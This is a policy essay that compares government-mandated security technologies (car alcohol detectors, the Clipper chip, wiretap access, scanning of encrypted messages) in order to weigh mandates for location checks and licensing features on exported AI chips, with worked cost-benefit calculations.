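Alcohol-impaired driving kills about 12,000 people a year in the United States, roughly 30% of all road deaths. In November 2021, in section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to issue a rule within three years requiring new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. A car could do this by measuring the driver's blood alcohol, monitoring their driving, or both.

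Courts and states already make some convicted drunk drivers use ignition interlocks, which won't let a car start until the driver passes a breath test. NHTSA considers them effective. But Congress required the new technology to be passive, meaning that the driver doesn't have to do anything. This spares sober drivers a breath test before every trip, but it also makes the technology much harder to develop.

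The research began long before the law, in 2008, when NHTSA and an industry-backed non-profit, the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, started a programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety. It is developing two sensors that any manufacturer could license. One measures alcohol in the driver's breath, and the other shines light into the skin when the driver touches a surface such as the start button. Several state highway safety offices have put a version of the breath sensor in their own vehicles, but drivers have to breathe towards it.

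By February 2026, 18 years after the programme began, no car in production could passively detect whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress. Driver-monitoring cameras are more common, but manufacturers designed most of them to detect drowsiness or inattention. Cameras can't measure alcohol, and drunk and tired drivers can look much alike.

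### A worked example of false alarms

NHTSA thinks the error rate of drunk-driving detectors near the legal alcohol limit is still unacceptably high. People make so many car journeys that even a very accurate detector might make too many errors.

A detector's specificity is the share of sober drivers that it correctly lets through. Suppose it is 99.9%, so the detector wrongly stops one sober driver in a thousand, and suppose sober people make 100 million car trips a day:

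wrongful refusals = sober trips × (1 − specificity) = 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 a day

Many of those people would only be late for work, but some would be trying to reach a hospital or leave a dangerous place.

The real number of trips is higher. NHTSA cites an estimate of 227 billion a year, or about 622 million a day. At 99.9% accuracy, that would mean about 622,000 errors a day and 227 million a year. NHTSA wrote that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, but that range fits an accuracy of 99.99% or 99.999%. The agency seems to have understated the problem by a factor of ten or more, unless it assumed that most errors would be harmless.

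Wrong refusals would also outnumber correct ones, because drunk trips are rare. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about 350,000 a day. A detector that caught 99.9% of them would correctly stop almost 350,000 drivers a day and wrongly stop 622,000, so nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. The two estimates come from different years and sources, and the CDC's may well be too low, but it would have to be almost twice as high for most refusals to be correct.

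If errors were purely random, letting drivers try again would cut the 100,000 wrongful refusals in the simple example to 100. But many errors probably have lasting causes. A sober driver with three drunk passengers, for instance, might fail a breath sensor every time. A retry also gives drunk drivers another chance to pass.

The accuracy a device needs depends on what it does after a detection. If a car only lit a warning on the dashboard, 100,000 false alarms a day would be a nuisance. NHTSA is testing such warnings, and it also worries about the opposite extreme, a car that detects impairment on the road and stops in its lane.

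An AI chip that shuts itself down has to be far more accurate than one that only reports. A false alarm in a location check takes up some of an investigator's time, but one in a licensing system stops a machine, and losing a few chips can interrupt a whole training run. If a licence check wrongly failed one chip in a thousand, a run on 10,000 chips would lose about ten at every check.

### The missed deadline

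NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000, but it had not proposed a rule by November, when the final rule was due. Congress allowed the agency up to three more years, until November 2027, if no rule can meet the general requirements of car safety law, but the agency must explain the delay to Congress every year.

Like the suspension clause in the 1970 emission law, this provision protects carmakers from a rule they cannot meet. But the 1970 deadline applied to carmakers, who had to justify any request for more time with their own test data. Section 24220 sets a deadline for the agency, and carmakers have no duty until it acts. A carmaker that improves its sensors now brings the rule closer for itself and its competitors, while one that waits faces no penalty. The deadline therefore gives carmakers little reason to hurry, which is a milder version of New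 Jersey's problem. There is no evidence that they have held back research on purpose, and the sensor programme predates the law by 13 years.

NHTSA also has trouble writing a test. A car safety standard must be objective enough that a manufacturer can be sure, before selling a car, whether it will pass. The agency can't test every model with a drunk person, so it has built a prototype device that imitates an impaired driver's breath. It also needs to learn how features of the car affect a sensor, but it can't, because no production car has one. This delays the test, and NHTSA can't require sensors until the test exists. The government could get around this by buying a small number of cars with experimental sensors.

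The test also leaves out attempts to get around the device. Imitation breath can show whether the sensor measures alcohol accurately, but not what happens when the driver opens a window, covers the sensor or asks a sober friend to start the car. Drunk drivers are less determined than a smuggling network, since they act on impulse and usually without equipment. But they have the car to themselves, and a trick that worked would spread quickly by word of mouth. They could also drive an older car, which the rule would not cover.

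Congress has kept the requirement but has not sped it up. In September 2025 members wrote to NHTSA urging full implementation (Dingell and Lujan (2025), *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, which uses the provision's original name). On 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off money for the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). A month later NHTSA told Congress that its findings had not changed materially since December 2024, and it gave no date for a rule. By late October it still had not formally proposed one (Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026)).

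Carmakers may be rewarded for adopting impaired-driving technology before the rule requires it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, plans to include features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. NHTSA is considering adding information about such technology to the programme that rates new cars for buyers. Either change would give a carmaker a reason to adopt the technology before its rivals, which the 2021 law does not.

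## Access features required in phones and encryption

Smart guns and alcohol detectors restrict the person using the device. Governments have also sought features that give officials access to phone calls, networks or private messages. These access features are the closest precedents for chip security features because both depend on secret keys and on hardware or software that users shouldn't be able to alter, and some users badly want to avoid them.

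An access feature can fail because the people it targets get around it, or it can work but be misused by a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or a government that abuses its powers. Critics tend to raise both objections at once, but the consequences differ. A feature that fails wastes money and may give officials false confidence, while misuse can leave honest users worse off than if the feature had never existed.

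### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T introduced the TSD-3600, a small unit that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted its calls. According to a government memo reproduced by the privacy group EPIC (1993), AT&T would have made 10,000 of them by April 1993. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) recounts that officials had feared for years that organised crime and terrorists would use encryption to escape wiretaps. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced an alternative called the Clipper chip.

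Clipper used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key that unlocks a user's communications. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes the design. Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government held a copy. When two Clipper phones started a call, they agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. They also had to exchange a block of data containing the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police who recorded the call under a court order could obtain the permanent key, unlock the temporary one and listen. According to Crypto Museum, the government guarded against abuse by splitting each permanent key between two federal agencies, so neither could unlock a call alone.

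In return, users got stronger encryption. AT&T's original units had 56-bit keys and Clipper had 80-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key would have had about 17 million times as many to try.

The government did not require anyone to use Clipper. The National Institute of Standards and Technology said in 1994 that escrow was available to the private sector on a "strictly voluntary" basis (NIST (1994)). Officials relied on purchasing and export rules instead. They agreed to buy a significant quantity of the Clipper phones, which cost more than $1,000 each, to encourage AT&T to cooperate. AT&T recalled its original units when the government announced Clipper (Crypto Museum). The government already used export controls to limit the spread of encryption, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*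 (1996) explains, and the administration offered to make Clipper products easier to export than other strong encryption.

In May 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, circulated a draft paper showing that a user could send a block of data that another Clipper chip would accept but that the police could not use. The user would still have the government's strong encryption, but the government would lose its access. The method was too slow to be convenient for phone calls, but it exposed a flaw in the part of the design meant to give police access.

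NIST replied that the government's basic objective had been met, because users would have very secure communications and police could still carry out lawful wiretaps. A computer scientist on the government's Clipper evaluation team said she didn't think the flaw undermined it. They were right about users who left the device alone, but a wiretap feature is mainly aimed at people who expect the police to be listening, and some of them would have had good reason to use Blaze's trick. The official evaluators did not report the problem, and an outsider found it about a year after Clipper was announced.

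Criminals did not need the flaw, since they could buy a different device or encrypt their messages before sending them through a Clipper phone. Steve Walker, who ran a computer security company, told Congress in May 1994 that there was no sound "business" case for the claim that escrow would preserve wiretaps (Walker (1994)). He also opposed export controls, which he thought hurt American businesses while the same encryption was routinely available abroad. His company stood to gain from looser controls, but his point about criminals was hard to answer as long as Clipper was voluntary. The FBI's answer was to argue for banning encryption that did not give the police access, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic account of why the policy failed. Congress never passed a ban.

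Other critics worried that someone might steal the stored keys or that a future government might abuse them. Phillip Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, warned the Senate in 1996 that the wrong technical infrastructure could let a bad government watch all its opponents. Hardly anyone used the system, so there is no evidence on whether the split keys would have stayed safe.

Blaze recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government ended up as the only major customer, and that most of the phones it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Foreign companies had little reason to buy a phone whose keys two American agencies held, and the escrow could put off American companies too. Blaze blames both the escrow and the price, though a programmed chip cost only $26. AT&T's phone device was the only product that ever contained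 the chip, and the scheme was dead by 1996. The government eased its export rules on encryption in 2000 without requiring escrow.

Clipper shows that a technology can arrive on time and still not achieve its purpose. The commercial lesson applies only partly to AI chips, because anyone could copy Zimmermann's encryption program for free, whereas a data centre that dislikes a feature in Nvidia's chips has few other suppliers.

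### Wiretap access in phone networks

In October 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress took a different approach to preserving wiretaps by passing the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required phone companies to build access into their networks. Digital exchanges and mobile phones were spreading, which made the old method of attaching a wire to a phone line less useful. Under the Act, a company that receives a court order must be able to isolate one customer's calls, identify the numbers involved and deliver both to the police without the customer noticing or other customers losing their privacy.

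The Act sets a performance standard, since it bars police agencies from dictating the design of equipment. A company that follows a technical standard agreed by its industry counts as complying. Congress authorised $500 million, largely to pay for changes to older equipment. A suspension clause let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grant more time if compliance was not reasonably achievable with available technology. The FCC moved the original deadline of October 1998 to June 2000.

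The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act avoided the Clipper chip's main weakness by putting the access feature in the phone company's network, where the person under surveillance can't remove it or leave it out. The phone company has no strong motive to defeat it. But the target can still encrypt a call. The Act doesn't require a company to decrypt communications unless the company provided the encryption and has the information needed to unlock it.

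Built-in access that a surveillance target can't disable is also useful to intruders. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the networks of Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The Journal said the hackers might have had access for months to the systems that the companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The New York Times reported the following month that the hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was monitoring.

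American agencies have confirmed only part of this. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecommunications companies. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. AT&T and Verizon later acknowledged the intrusions. China denied involvement.

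The agencies' statement did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or used them to set up their own wiretaps. Much of the damage would probably have happened without the 1994 Act, because phone companies keep call records for their own purposes and hackers with deep access to a network can intercept calls in other ways. But the Act added a place where information about surveillance targets was collected. If the Times was right, the most damaging theft was of a list of those targets, because a foreign government could use it to learn which of its agents the FBI had found.

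The Act requires companies to ensure that a wiretap can be activated only with lawful authority and the involvement of one of their own employees. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that this provision also obliged them to secure their networks against intruders, but it withdrew the ruling that November. The requirement to provide wiretap access has been in force for three decades, but the scope of the duty to secure that access is still in dispute.

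The intrusions also changed the official advice on encryption. In December 2024 the cybersecurity agency urged senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the British government had spent years trying to access.

### Finding abuse material in encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries a message can't read it. This protects users from hackers and from the company itself, but it also prevents the company from looking for images of child sexual abuse on its servers.

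Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, a power that is technology forcing in the plainest sense. Ofcom can issue a "technology notice" ordering a company to use accredited technology to find abuse material, including in private messages. Alternatively, the notice can require the company to use "best endeavours to develop or source technology" that meets minimum standards of accuracy, as Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

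A duty to try is much weaker than a duty to succeed. A company that works hard on detection but fails has still complied, so Ofcom has to judge whether it tried hard enough. The head of the EPA faced a similar problem in 1973, when he seriously doubted Chrysler's good faith but accepted it anyway.

Engineers called the power incompatible with end-to-end encryption because there are only two obvious places to scan. A company can scan messages on its servers, but only if it can decrypt them, which means they are no longer end-to-end encrypted. Or it can put a scanner on each phone to check images before they are encrypted, usually by comparing a digital fingerprint of each image, called a hash, with those of known material. The encryption still works, but it no longer guarantees privacy, because software on the phone examines the message for somebody else.

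Offenders might evade the scanner by altering an image or switching to another app. Britain's National Crime Agency, which supports detection, told Ofcom that the technology would need to adapt as offenders changed their methods. The scanner might also be misused, since whoever controls the list decides what it looks for, and a later government could add political material. In their responses to Ofcom, the Internet Society and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, warned that attackers might be able to recreate images from the hashes.

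Signal and WhatsApp said in 2023 that they would rather leave Britain, or be blocked there, than weaken their encryption. On 6 September that year, as the bill neared its final stages, a government minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice requiring a technology only where its use was technically feasible and it met the accuracy standards. Some campaigners took this as a retreat, but ministers said the policy had not changed, and the power stayed in the Act. A minister's assurance is weaker than a suspension clause because, although it guides how the regulator reads the law, a later government could take a different view.

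Ofcom opened a consultation on the power in December 2024 and sent its advice to the government on 8 May 2026. The government published the standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September, almost three years after the Act became law.

Ofcom's draft from May shows how a regulator can measure a security technology when a simple laboratory test isn't available. A developer answers questions about its product, and an assessor gives each answer five points for robust evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations and zero for anything worse. The product must score at least 80 out of 100 on performance testing and at least 40 on each of the other objectives. It must also average at least 60 on each of four broader principles and overall. The draft sets no maximum false positive rate but requires developers to measure the rate.

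One of the objectives rated at 40 concerns resistance to attacks and evasion. If it has five questions, a product with robust evidence on two of them and none on the other three would earn 10 points out of 25, which is exactly 40%. The product could be accredited with almost no evidence about most of the ways to evade it, provided it did well enough on the other objectives.

The assessment also relies mostly on documents. Ofcom considered independent performance tests but did not include them in the standards. It acknowledged that even if it told developers which data to use, it would have no straightforward way to know whether they had tested honestly. Testing a product on a particular service can come later, when Ofcom is deciding whether to issue a notice.

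Ofcom postponed the dispute over encryption in the same way. The standards measure a technology's accuracy apart from any particular service, so accreditation doesn't show that it works in encrypted messages or that it can do so without exposing them. In its response to consultees, Ofcom declined to rule out any type of technology, and it noted that "suitable technology may not currently exist" without taking a view. It says it will consider privacy, free expression and less intrusive options before it issues any notice. This procedure is defensible because the risks depend on the service, but it doesn't answer the main question for developers and messaging companies, which is whether any technology is suitable for encrypted messages.

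As of late 2026, Ofcom still has to accredit a product before it can order a company to use it. The power to require best endeavours doesn't seem to need that step, so the Act may now make it easier to force new technology than to require existing technology. Separately, Ofcom is tightening other rules, and on 16 November it announced that sites and apps must take stronger measures against child abuse material (Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026)).

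Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025), which draws on advice from barristers, argues that notices would in effect end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in Britain and breach the rights to privacy and free expression. No court has tested this argument. The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, urged Ofcom to regulate for outcomes instead of extending the use of accredited technologies (FIPR (2026)). This would be a performance standard, and it would let companies use methods that don't involve reading messages, such as limiting how adults can contact children. But Ofcom would find it hard to measure how much abuse material remains in messages it can't read.

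### Where a location check differs

A location check tells officials much less than these features do, and gives them much less control.

| Feature | What it gives officials | How it could fail | How the wrong party could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's key escrow | The content of calls | Users avoid the device or disable the access | Decrypt calls with stolen keys |
| Wiretap access in phone networks | Calls and the numbers involved | Targets encrypt their calls | Find out who is under surveillance, or listen in |
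| Scanning of private messages | Reports of matching images | Offenders alter images or change apps | Search for other material |
| Delay-based location check | A limit on a chip's distance from a server | Smugglers extract the chip's key | Learn where chips are |
| Licence that expires | The power to stop a chip | Owners bypass the licence | Stop other people's chips |

The server that times a chip's replies does not need the customer's data and can't switch the chip off. It needs only the chip's public key, so the system does not require a store of secret keys, as Clipper did. An intruder could falsify the server's records, which would help smugglers, but could not use the server to read what the chips were computing.

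The objection that chip tracking adds vulnerabilities is therefore much weaker than the same objection to escrow or message scanning. The most valuable thing to steal would probably be the register of each chip's location and user that the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep. Much of that information would not be secret, because large data centres are hard to hide, but a foreign government might still want to know which customers have which chips. After the 2024 intrusions, the register should be treated as a security risk.

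Access requirements have also tended to expand. The 1994 wiretap law was written for telephone networks, and in 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband and some internet calls. A law on chip location could expand too. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act does not call for kill switches, but Congress could add them later. That risk is a stronger reason to write limits into the law, as Congress did for encryption in 1994, than to reject location checks.

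Location checks share Clipper's other weakness, which is that the people they are meant to catch physically hold the device. On this point, wiretaps in a phone network are a misleadingly encouraging precedent.

Chips that need a licence to run are much closer to access features. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences could refuse to renew them for a whole country's data centres. An allied government might reasonably worry about that even if it trusted the current administration. Making such a feature harder to remove reduces the risk of failure but makes misuse worse. If an attacker took over the licensing system, the tamper resistance that stopped smugglers from disabling the feature would also stop honest owners.

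## Weighing a mandate for a device that may fail

Nobody knows whether a tamper-resistant chip will be ready on time, or how long it would withstand attackers. A government that requires one needs to justify the requirement to the companies that must build it, and to show that the likely gains exceed the likely losses, including losses from a chip that is delivered but doesn't work.

### Demanding the impossible

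The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a system of rules can be so defective that it stops being law, for example by demanding what people can't do. Nobody can use a rule that demands the impossible to decide how to behave, and officials who enforce it punish people who couldn't have obeyed it.

Fuller also argued that lawmakers cannot defend excessive demands as a teacher can. A teacher may ask pupils for more than they can manage in order to stretch them, and can honestly praise what they achieve if they fall short. An official whose rule proves impossible has to punish people unjustly or ignore the breach, and ignoring it weakens respect for the law. Ruckelshaus faced something close to this choice in 1973, when he doubted Chrysler's good faith but could not bring himself to close the company.

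Supporters of technology forcing can reply that a well-written rule doesn't require the impossible. A performance standard lets a company choose its own method, and several years' notice gives it time to find one. If a company tries in good faith and fails, a suspension clause allows the official to be lenient within the law, so the official no longer faces Fuller's choice. A company can also comply by leaving the market, since a chip rule would only prohibit exporting chips without the feature.

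I think this reply mostly works, but it depends on the details. A year's notice is enough for a firmware update but not for a new chip design, which takes two to three years. Leaving the market is also a harsh option when most customers are abroad, and it hurts lawful buyers. A foreign privacy law could also forbid what the American rule requires, leaving a company unable to obey both. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) directs Commerce to explain how its rules apply in such countries and to be flexible where necessary.

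The reply is much weaker for a rule that names a device. If the device can't be made to work, a company will fail to comply no matter how hard it tries. A company that finds a better method breaks the law by using it instead. A suspension clause helps only the first company. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) avoided this problem as early as July 2025 by giving exporters a choice of methods.

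Security adds a difficulty that Fuller didn't discuss. A rule that a chip must never be bypassed holds the chipmaker responsible for what attackers manage to do years later. A fairer rule would state how hard the chip must be to defeat when it goes on sale. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* offers draft wording for such a rule. A chip would qualify for easier export if removing its security took a lot of time or money per chip. Companies would have to report successful attacks, and BIS could withdraw the approval, but a chipmaker whose design was later defeated would not have broken the law.

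### The break-even calculation

A fair rule can still be a bad one. To compare gains and losses, let p be the chance that a working device arrives in time, s the share of diversion it then stops, and V the value of stopping all diversion for a year. C is the direct cost, and L is the indirect loss from damaged trust, new security holes and false confidence. The mandate pays if:

p × s × V > C + L

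The published figures for a delay-based location check make this look easy. The CAIS Action Fund estimates that the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 were worth at least $5 billion. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware and landmark servers would cost up to $13.5 million in the first year. That is 0.27% of $5 billion, so the check covers its direct cost if p × s is above about 0.3%. This means stopping about 380 of the smuggled chips, less than a sixth of the number in the Malaysian case.

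This result barely depends on when the check would be ready. Avellar and Grunewald expect it to take about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates it highly feasible but estimates two to four years, which would miss the bill's deadline. Even with only a 10% chance of meeting the deadline, a check that stopped 3% of diversion would pay for itself.

But p and s should measure only what the mandate adds. Nvidia's software already estimates location from signal delay, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. If Nvidia's rules for its customers stopped 10% of diversion and a law raised that to 30%, the law's effect would be 20 percentage points.

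The direct cost estimate is also too low because it leaves out the cost of investigating alarms. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave the agency short of money. Suppose BIS spent a tenth of that, $45 million, on following up failed checks. The table shows the break-even point under this and some harsher assumptions. Only the first row uses published costs; I chose the other figures to show how much the break-even point depends on the assumptions.

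| Assumptions for one year | V | C + L | p × s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check at its published cost | $5 billion | $13.5 million | 0.3% |
| Plus $45 million to investigate alarms | $5 billion | $58.5 million | 1.2% |
| Same costs, a tenth as much smuggling | $500 million | $58.5 million | 11.7% |
| Original smuggling estimate, plus $500 million of indirect losses | $5 billion | $558.5 million | 11.2% |
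| Security module costing $1 billion, plus the same indirect losses | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | 30% |

A location check could plausibly meet a threshold of 11 or 12%. A 30% threshold is much harder for a tamper-resistant module to meet, because even with a 50% chance of arriving on time, it would have to stop 60% of diversion.

### A chip's price is not its security value

All these calculations use the price of the smuggled chips as the measure of harm, which is wrong. The chipmaker was paid, so the United States didn't lose $5 billion in 2024. It lost part of its lead over China in AI and military technology, and that loss could be far larger or far smaller than the price of the chips.

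CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives one reason to think that stopping chip smuggling is worth a lot. Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. This is good evidence that foreign chips matter to Chinese developers, but it doesn't separate smuggled chips from chips bought lawfully. Some buyers who couldn't get smuggled chips would instead rent chips in another country, so stopping smuggling would remove only part of the harm.

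A break-even estimate may be more useful. If the mandate stopped 10% of diversion, or 14,000 chips, at a cost of $58.5 million, it would be worthwhile as long as keeping one chip out of China was worth about $4,200 to American security. If indirect losses added another $500 million, that threshold would rise to about $40,000. Officials can't calculate the security value of a chip precisely, but they can say whether they think it is above $4,200.

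### Lost trust and new vulnerabilities

L is the hardest term to estimate, and opponents of the bill are right that it could be much bigger than C. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that companies may have good commercial reasons to offer location verification, but that a government mandate would make American control over the technology appear to be growing. If so, the same software would damage trust more if the law required it than if companies chose to offer it.

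A small loss of sales could cancel the mandate's benefit. On the price-based figures, a mandate that stopped 10% of diversion would be worth $500 million, or $441.5 million after direct costs. At $40,000 a chip, losing the sale of about 11,000 chips would cancel that. Counting the full price overstates the loss a little, because the chipmaker would also save the cost of making the chips. The CAIS Action Fund says that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for a single Nvidia model, the H20. Huawei therefore has few chips to spare for foreign customers, which rules out a mass switch. But 11,000 chips is less than 6% of its output, so it might still take enough sales to cancel the benefit.

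The second indirect loss comes from security holes, the objection raised in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The risk from a simple timed reply seems small, but even a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion incident would cost $100 million a year on average, more than seven times the published direct cost. Both the chance of an incident and the damage could easily be higher for licences that can switch chips off.

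### False confidence

A device that fails visibly wastes money, but one that fails unnoticed can be worse than no device, because people still act on its output.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's early system relied heavily on routine inspections of nuclear facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began drawing on a much wider range of information about each state. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that chip inspections should also be one part of a larger system, designed to find cheating as well as confirm what owners declare. A location check has the same limitation as routine inspections, because it tests only the chips that owners have registered.

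For export controls, the main danger is that the government relaxes other rules because it trusts the check. Suppose it allows 100,000 chips a year into a group of risky countries, and smugglers divert 10% of them. A check that stops half of this diversion cuts the number from 10,000 chips to 5,000. If the government then doubles exports to 200,000, smugglers again get 10,000. If diversion grows in proportion to exports, the security gain disappears once exports have grown by a factor of:

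1 ÷ (1 − s)

If attempted diversion grows in proportion to exports, a check that stops 50% of diversion lets exports double without increasing the number of diverted chips, while one that stops 20% lets them grow only 1.25 times. Officials who believed that the check stopped 90% of diversion might think a tenfold increase in exports was safe. If it really stopped 20%, that increase would raise the number of diverted chips from 10,000 to 80,000.

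The extra lawful sales would benefit buyers as well as chipmakers, and a government might reasonably accept some diversion to get those benefits, as long as it does so knowingly. It would be safer to require the check first, measure how often smugglers defeat it, and only then decide whether to relax any restrictions.

### When smugglers learn

The formula treats s as fixed, but smugglers adapt. According to Avellar and Grunewald, they could use private fibre-optic lines to make a distant chip's replies arrive sooner. Using video inspections instead would have the same problem, since smugglers could send the inspector live AI-generated video of a data centre that doesn't exist. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests that smugglers adapt to in-person inspections too.

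Suppose a device has a 50% chance of arriving in time, stops 50% of diversion in its first year, and becomes a third less effective each year after that. By the fifth year it stops only about 10%. If stopping all diversion is worth $5 billion a year, the expected benefit is $1.25 billion in the first year and about $3.3 billion over five years. A location check costing $58.5 million a year would still be worth far more than it costs. An official who looked only at the first year would also approve a security module costing $1 billion a year, but the module's cost would exceed its expected benefit in every later year, and over all five years it would cost $1.7 billion more than it is worth.

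Defenders can also adapt by updating software and adding landmark servers near places where diversion is common, and each prosecution may remove a smuggling network along with its knowledge. Software can therefore keep up for some time. A flaw in a chip's hardware, however, lasts until someone replaces the chip, so it makes sense to demand much better evidence of resistance to circumvention before requiring hardware than before requiring software.

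The decline may also be sudden. If one network finds a cheap way to defeat the device and sells it to others, s could fall from 50% to almost nothing within months. BIS might not notice, because the chips would appear to be in the right place. Regular attacks by paid experts would give some warning, so a mandate should fund them every year, not only before the rule takes effect.

### Putting the duty on the wrong company

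A rule can also reduce safety through its effect on honest companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this for AI software. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how much to spend on making it safe. A specialist company then adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer still. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final product's safety, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

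In the simplest example from Laufer and colleagues, the final product reaches a safety level of 0.5 with no regulation. If the regulator requires 0.49 from the specialist alone, safety falls to 0.49. If the companies split the revenue equally, for instance, the developer spends nothing on safety because it knows the specialist must do the work to comply. The developer's profit rises and the specialist's falls almost to zero. They prove that in this version of the model, some weak requirement on the specialist always has this effect, provided both companies get a share of the revenue.

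Better-placed rules have the opposite effect. When the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each company wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust it to do so. The law commits both to investing, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

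The chip industry has a similar structure. Nvidia designs the chip, and server makers and cloud companies decide how to install and guard it. If the law lets a cloud company comply through audits, the chipmaker may have less reason to build security into the chip. A strict duty on both the chipmaker and the cloud company might avoid this.

However, the model assumes that the regulator can see how safe the product is and that everyone complies. It also assumes that companies know what safety costs, which rules out the possibility that the technology fails to arrive. Most importantly, nobody in the model tries to defeat the safety feature. In the chip trade, some downstream companies are smugglers, and they earn more from a chip with weaker security. Adding smugglers to the model could strengthen the case for putting the duty on the chipmaker, but it could also mean that no requirement achieves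 the level of security the regulator wants.

### Paying for the device

Instead of mandating a device, a government could reward companies for developing it. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* for rewarding AI companies that invest in safety, on the model of the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. Hundreds of approved drugs followed. The companies already had plenty of money, so the credit worked by changing which project they chose next. Chipmakers also have plenty of money, so a credit could influence them in the same way.

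Nvidia could claim a credit for chip security work that it would have done anyway, since it already sells features that protect customers' data. A prize for a chip that survives a fixed period of attack by experts would avoid this problem because it pays for a result.

Research funding is also justified at much lower odds of success than a mandate is. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should spend heavily on preparing for advanced AI while avoiding early, rigid rules, and that the stakes are high enough to justify a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted. By the same reasoning, a research programme with a 5% chance of producing a module that stops 20% of diversion would be worth $50 million a year on the price-based figures. L would be close to zero, since nobody would have to buy a chip with an untested feature. For a mandate with the same odds,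 the harm from lost trust could far exceed the benefit.

Government purchasing goes further by creating customers. Winter and Bullock suggest making security standards a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Defense Department does with its cybersecurity certification for contractors. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, in which the government used its buying power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. But the vaccines had a huge market, whereas the government ended up as almost the only customer for the Clipper phone. Demand for a secure chip would be somewhere between the two, because AI developers who fear theft might buy it but ordinary data centres might see no reason to pay more.

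Funding and purchasing can raise p, but they don't put the device into the chips that smugglers buy. Only a rule or a reward that applies to exported chips can raise s.

### Making exports conditional on security

Burga's proposal does cover exports. He works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and based it on the export rules of early 2025, which let a company in many countries import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. He would cut that limit to 200 in countries where he suspects diversion, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. A chipmaker could choose not to develop the feature, but it would sell fewer chips.

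Chips with location checks could qualify for the rewards after 60 days, while features that limit a smuggled chip's performance would count from ten months. Burga sensibly thinks a blanket requirement would be reasonable for location checks, since the chips can already do them, but could backfire for features that still need years of research.

He also prefers tightening the rules for insecure chips to loosening them for secure ones. That way, if the security feature failed, smugglers could get no more chips than under the existing rules. This solves most of the false confidence problem, though it would annoy chipmakers and their customers.

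The lower limit would be less of an obstacle than it sounds, though. A smuggler who wanted 2,400 chips would need 12 shell companies instead of two. At a few thousand dollars each, the extra ten would cost perhaps $30,000 to $50,000, while the 2,400-chip order in the Malaysian case was worth $120 million. That expense wouldn't deter a smuggler, although more companies would mean more paperwork, bank accounts and chances to get caught.

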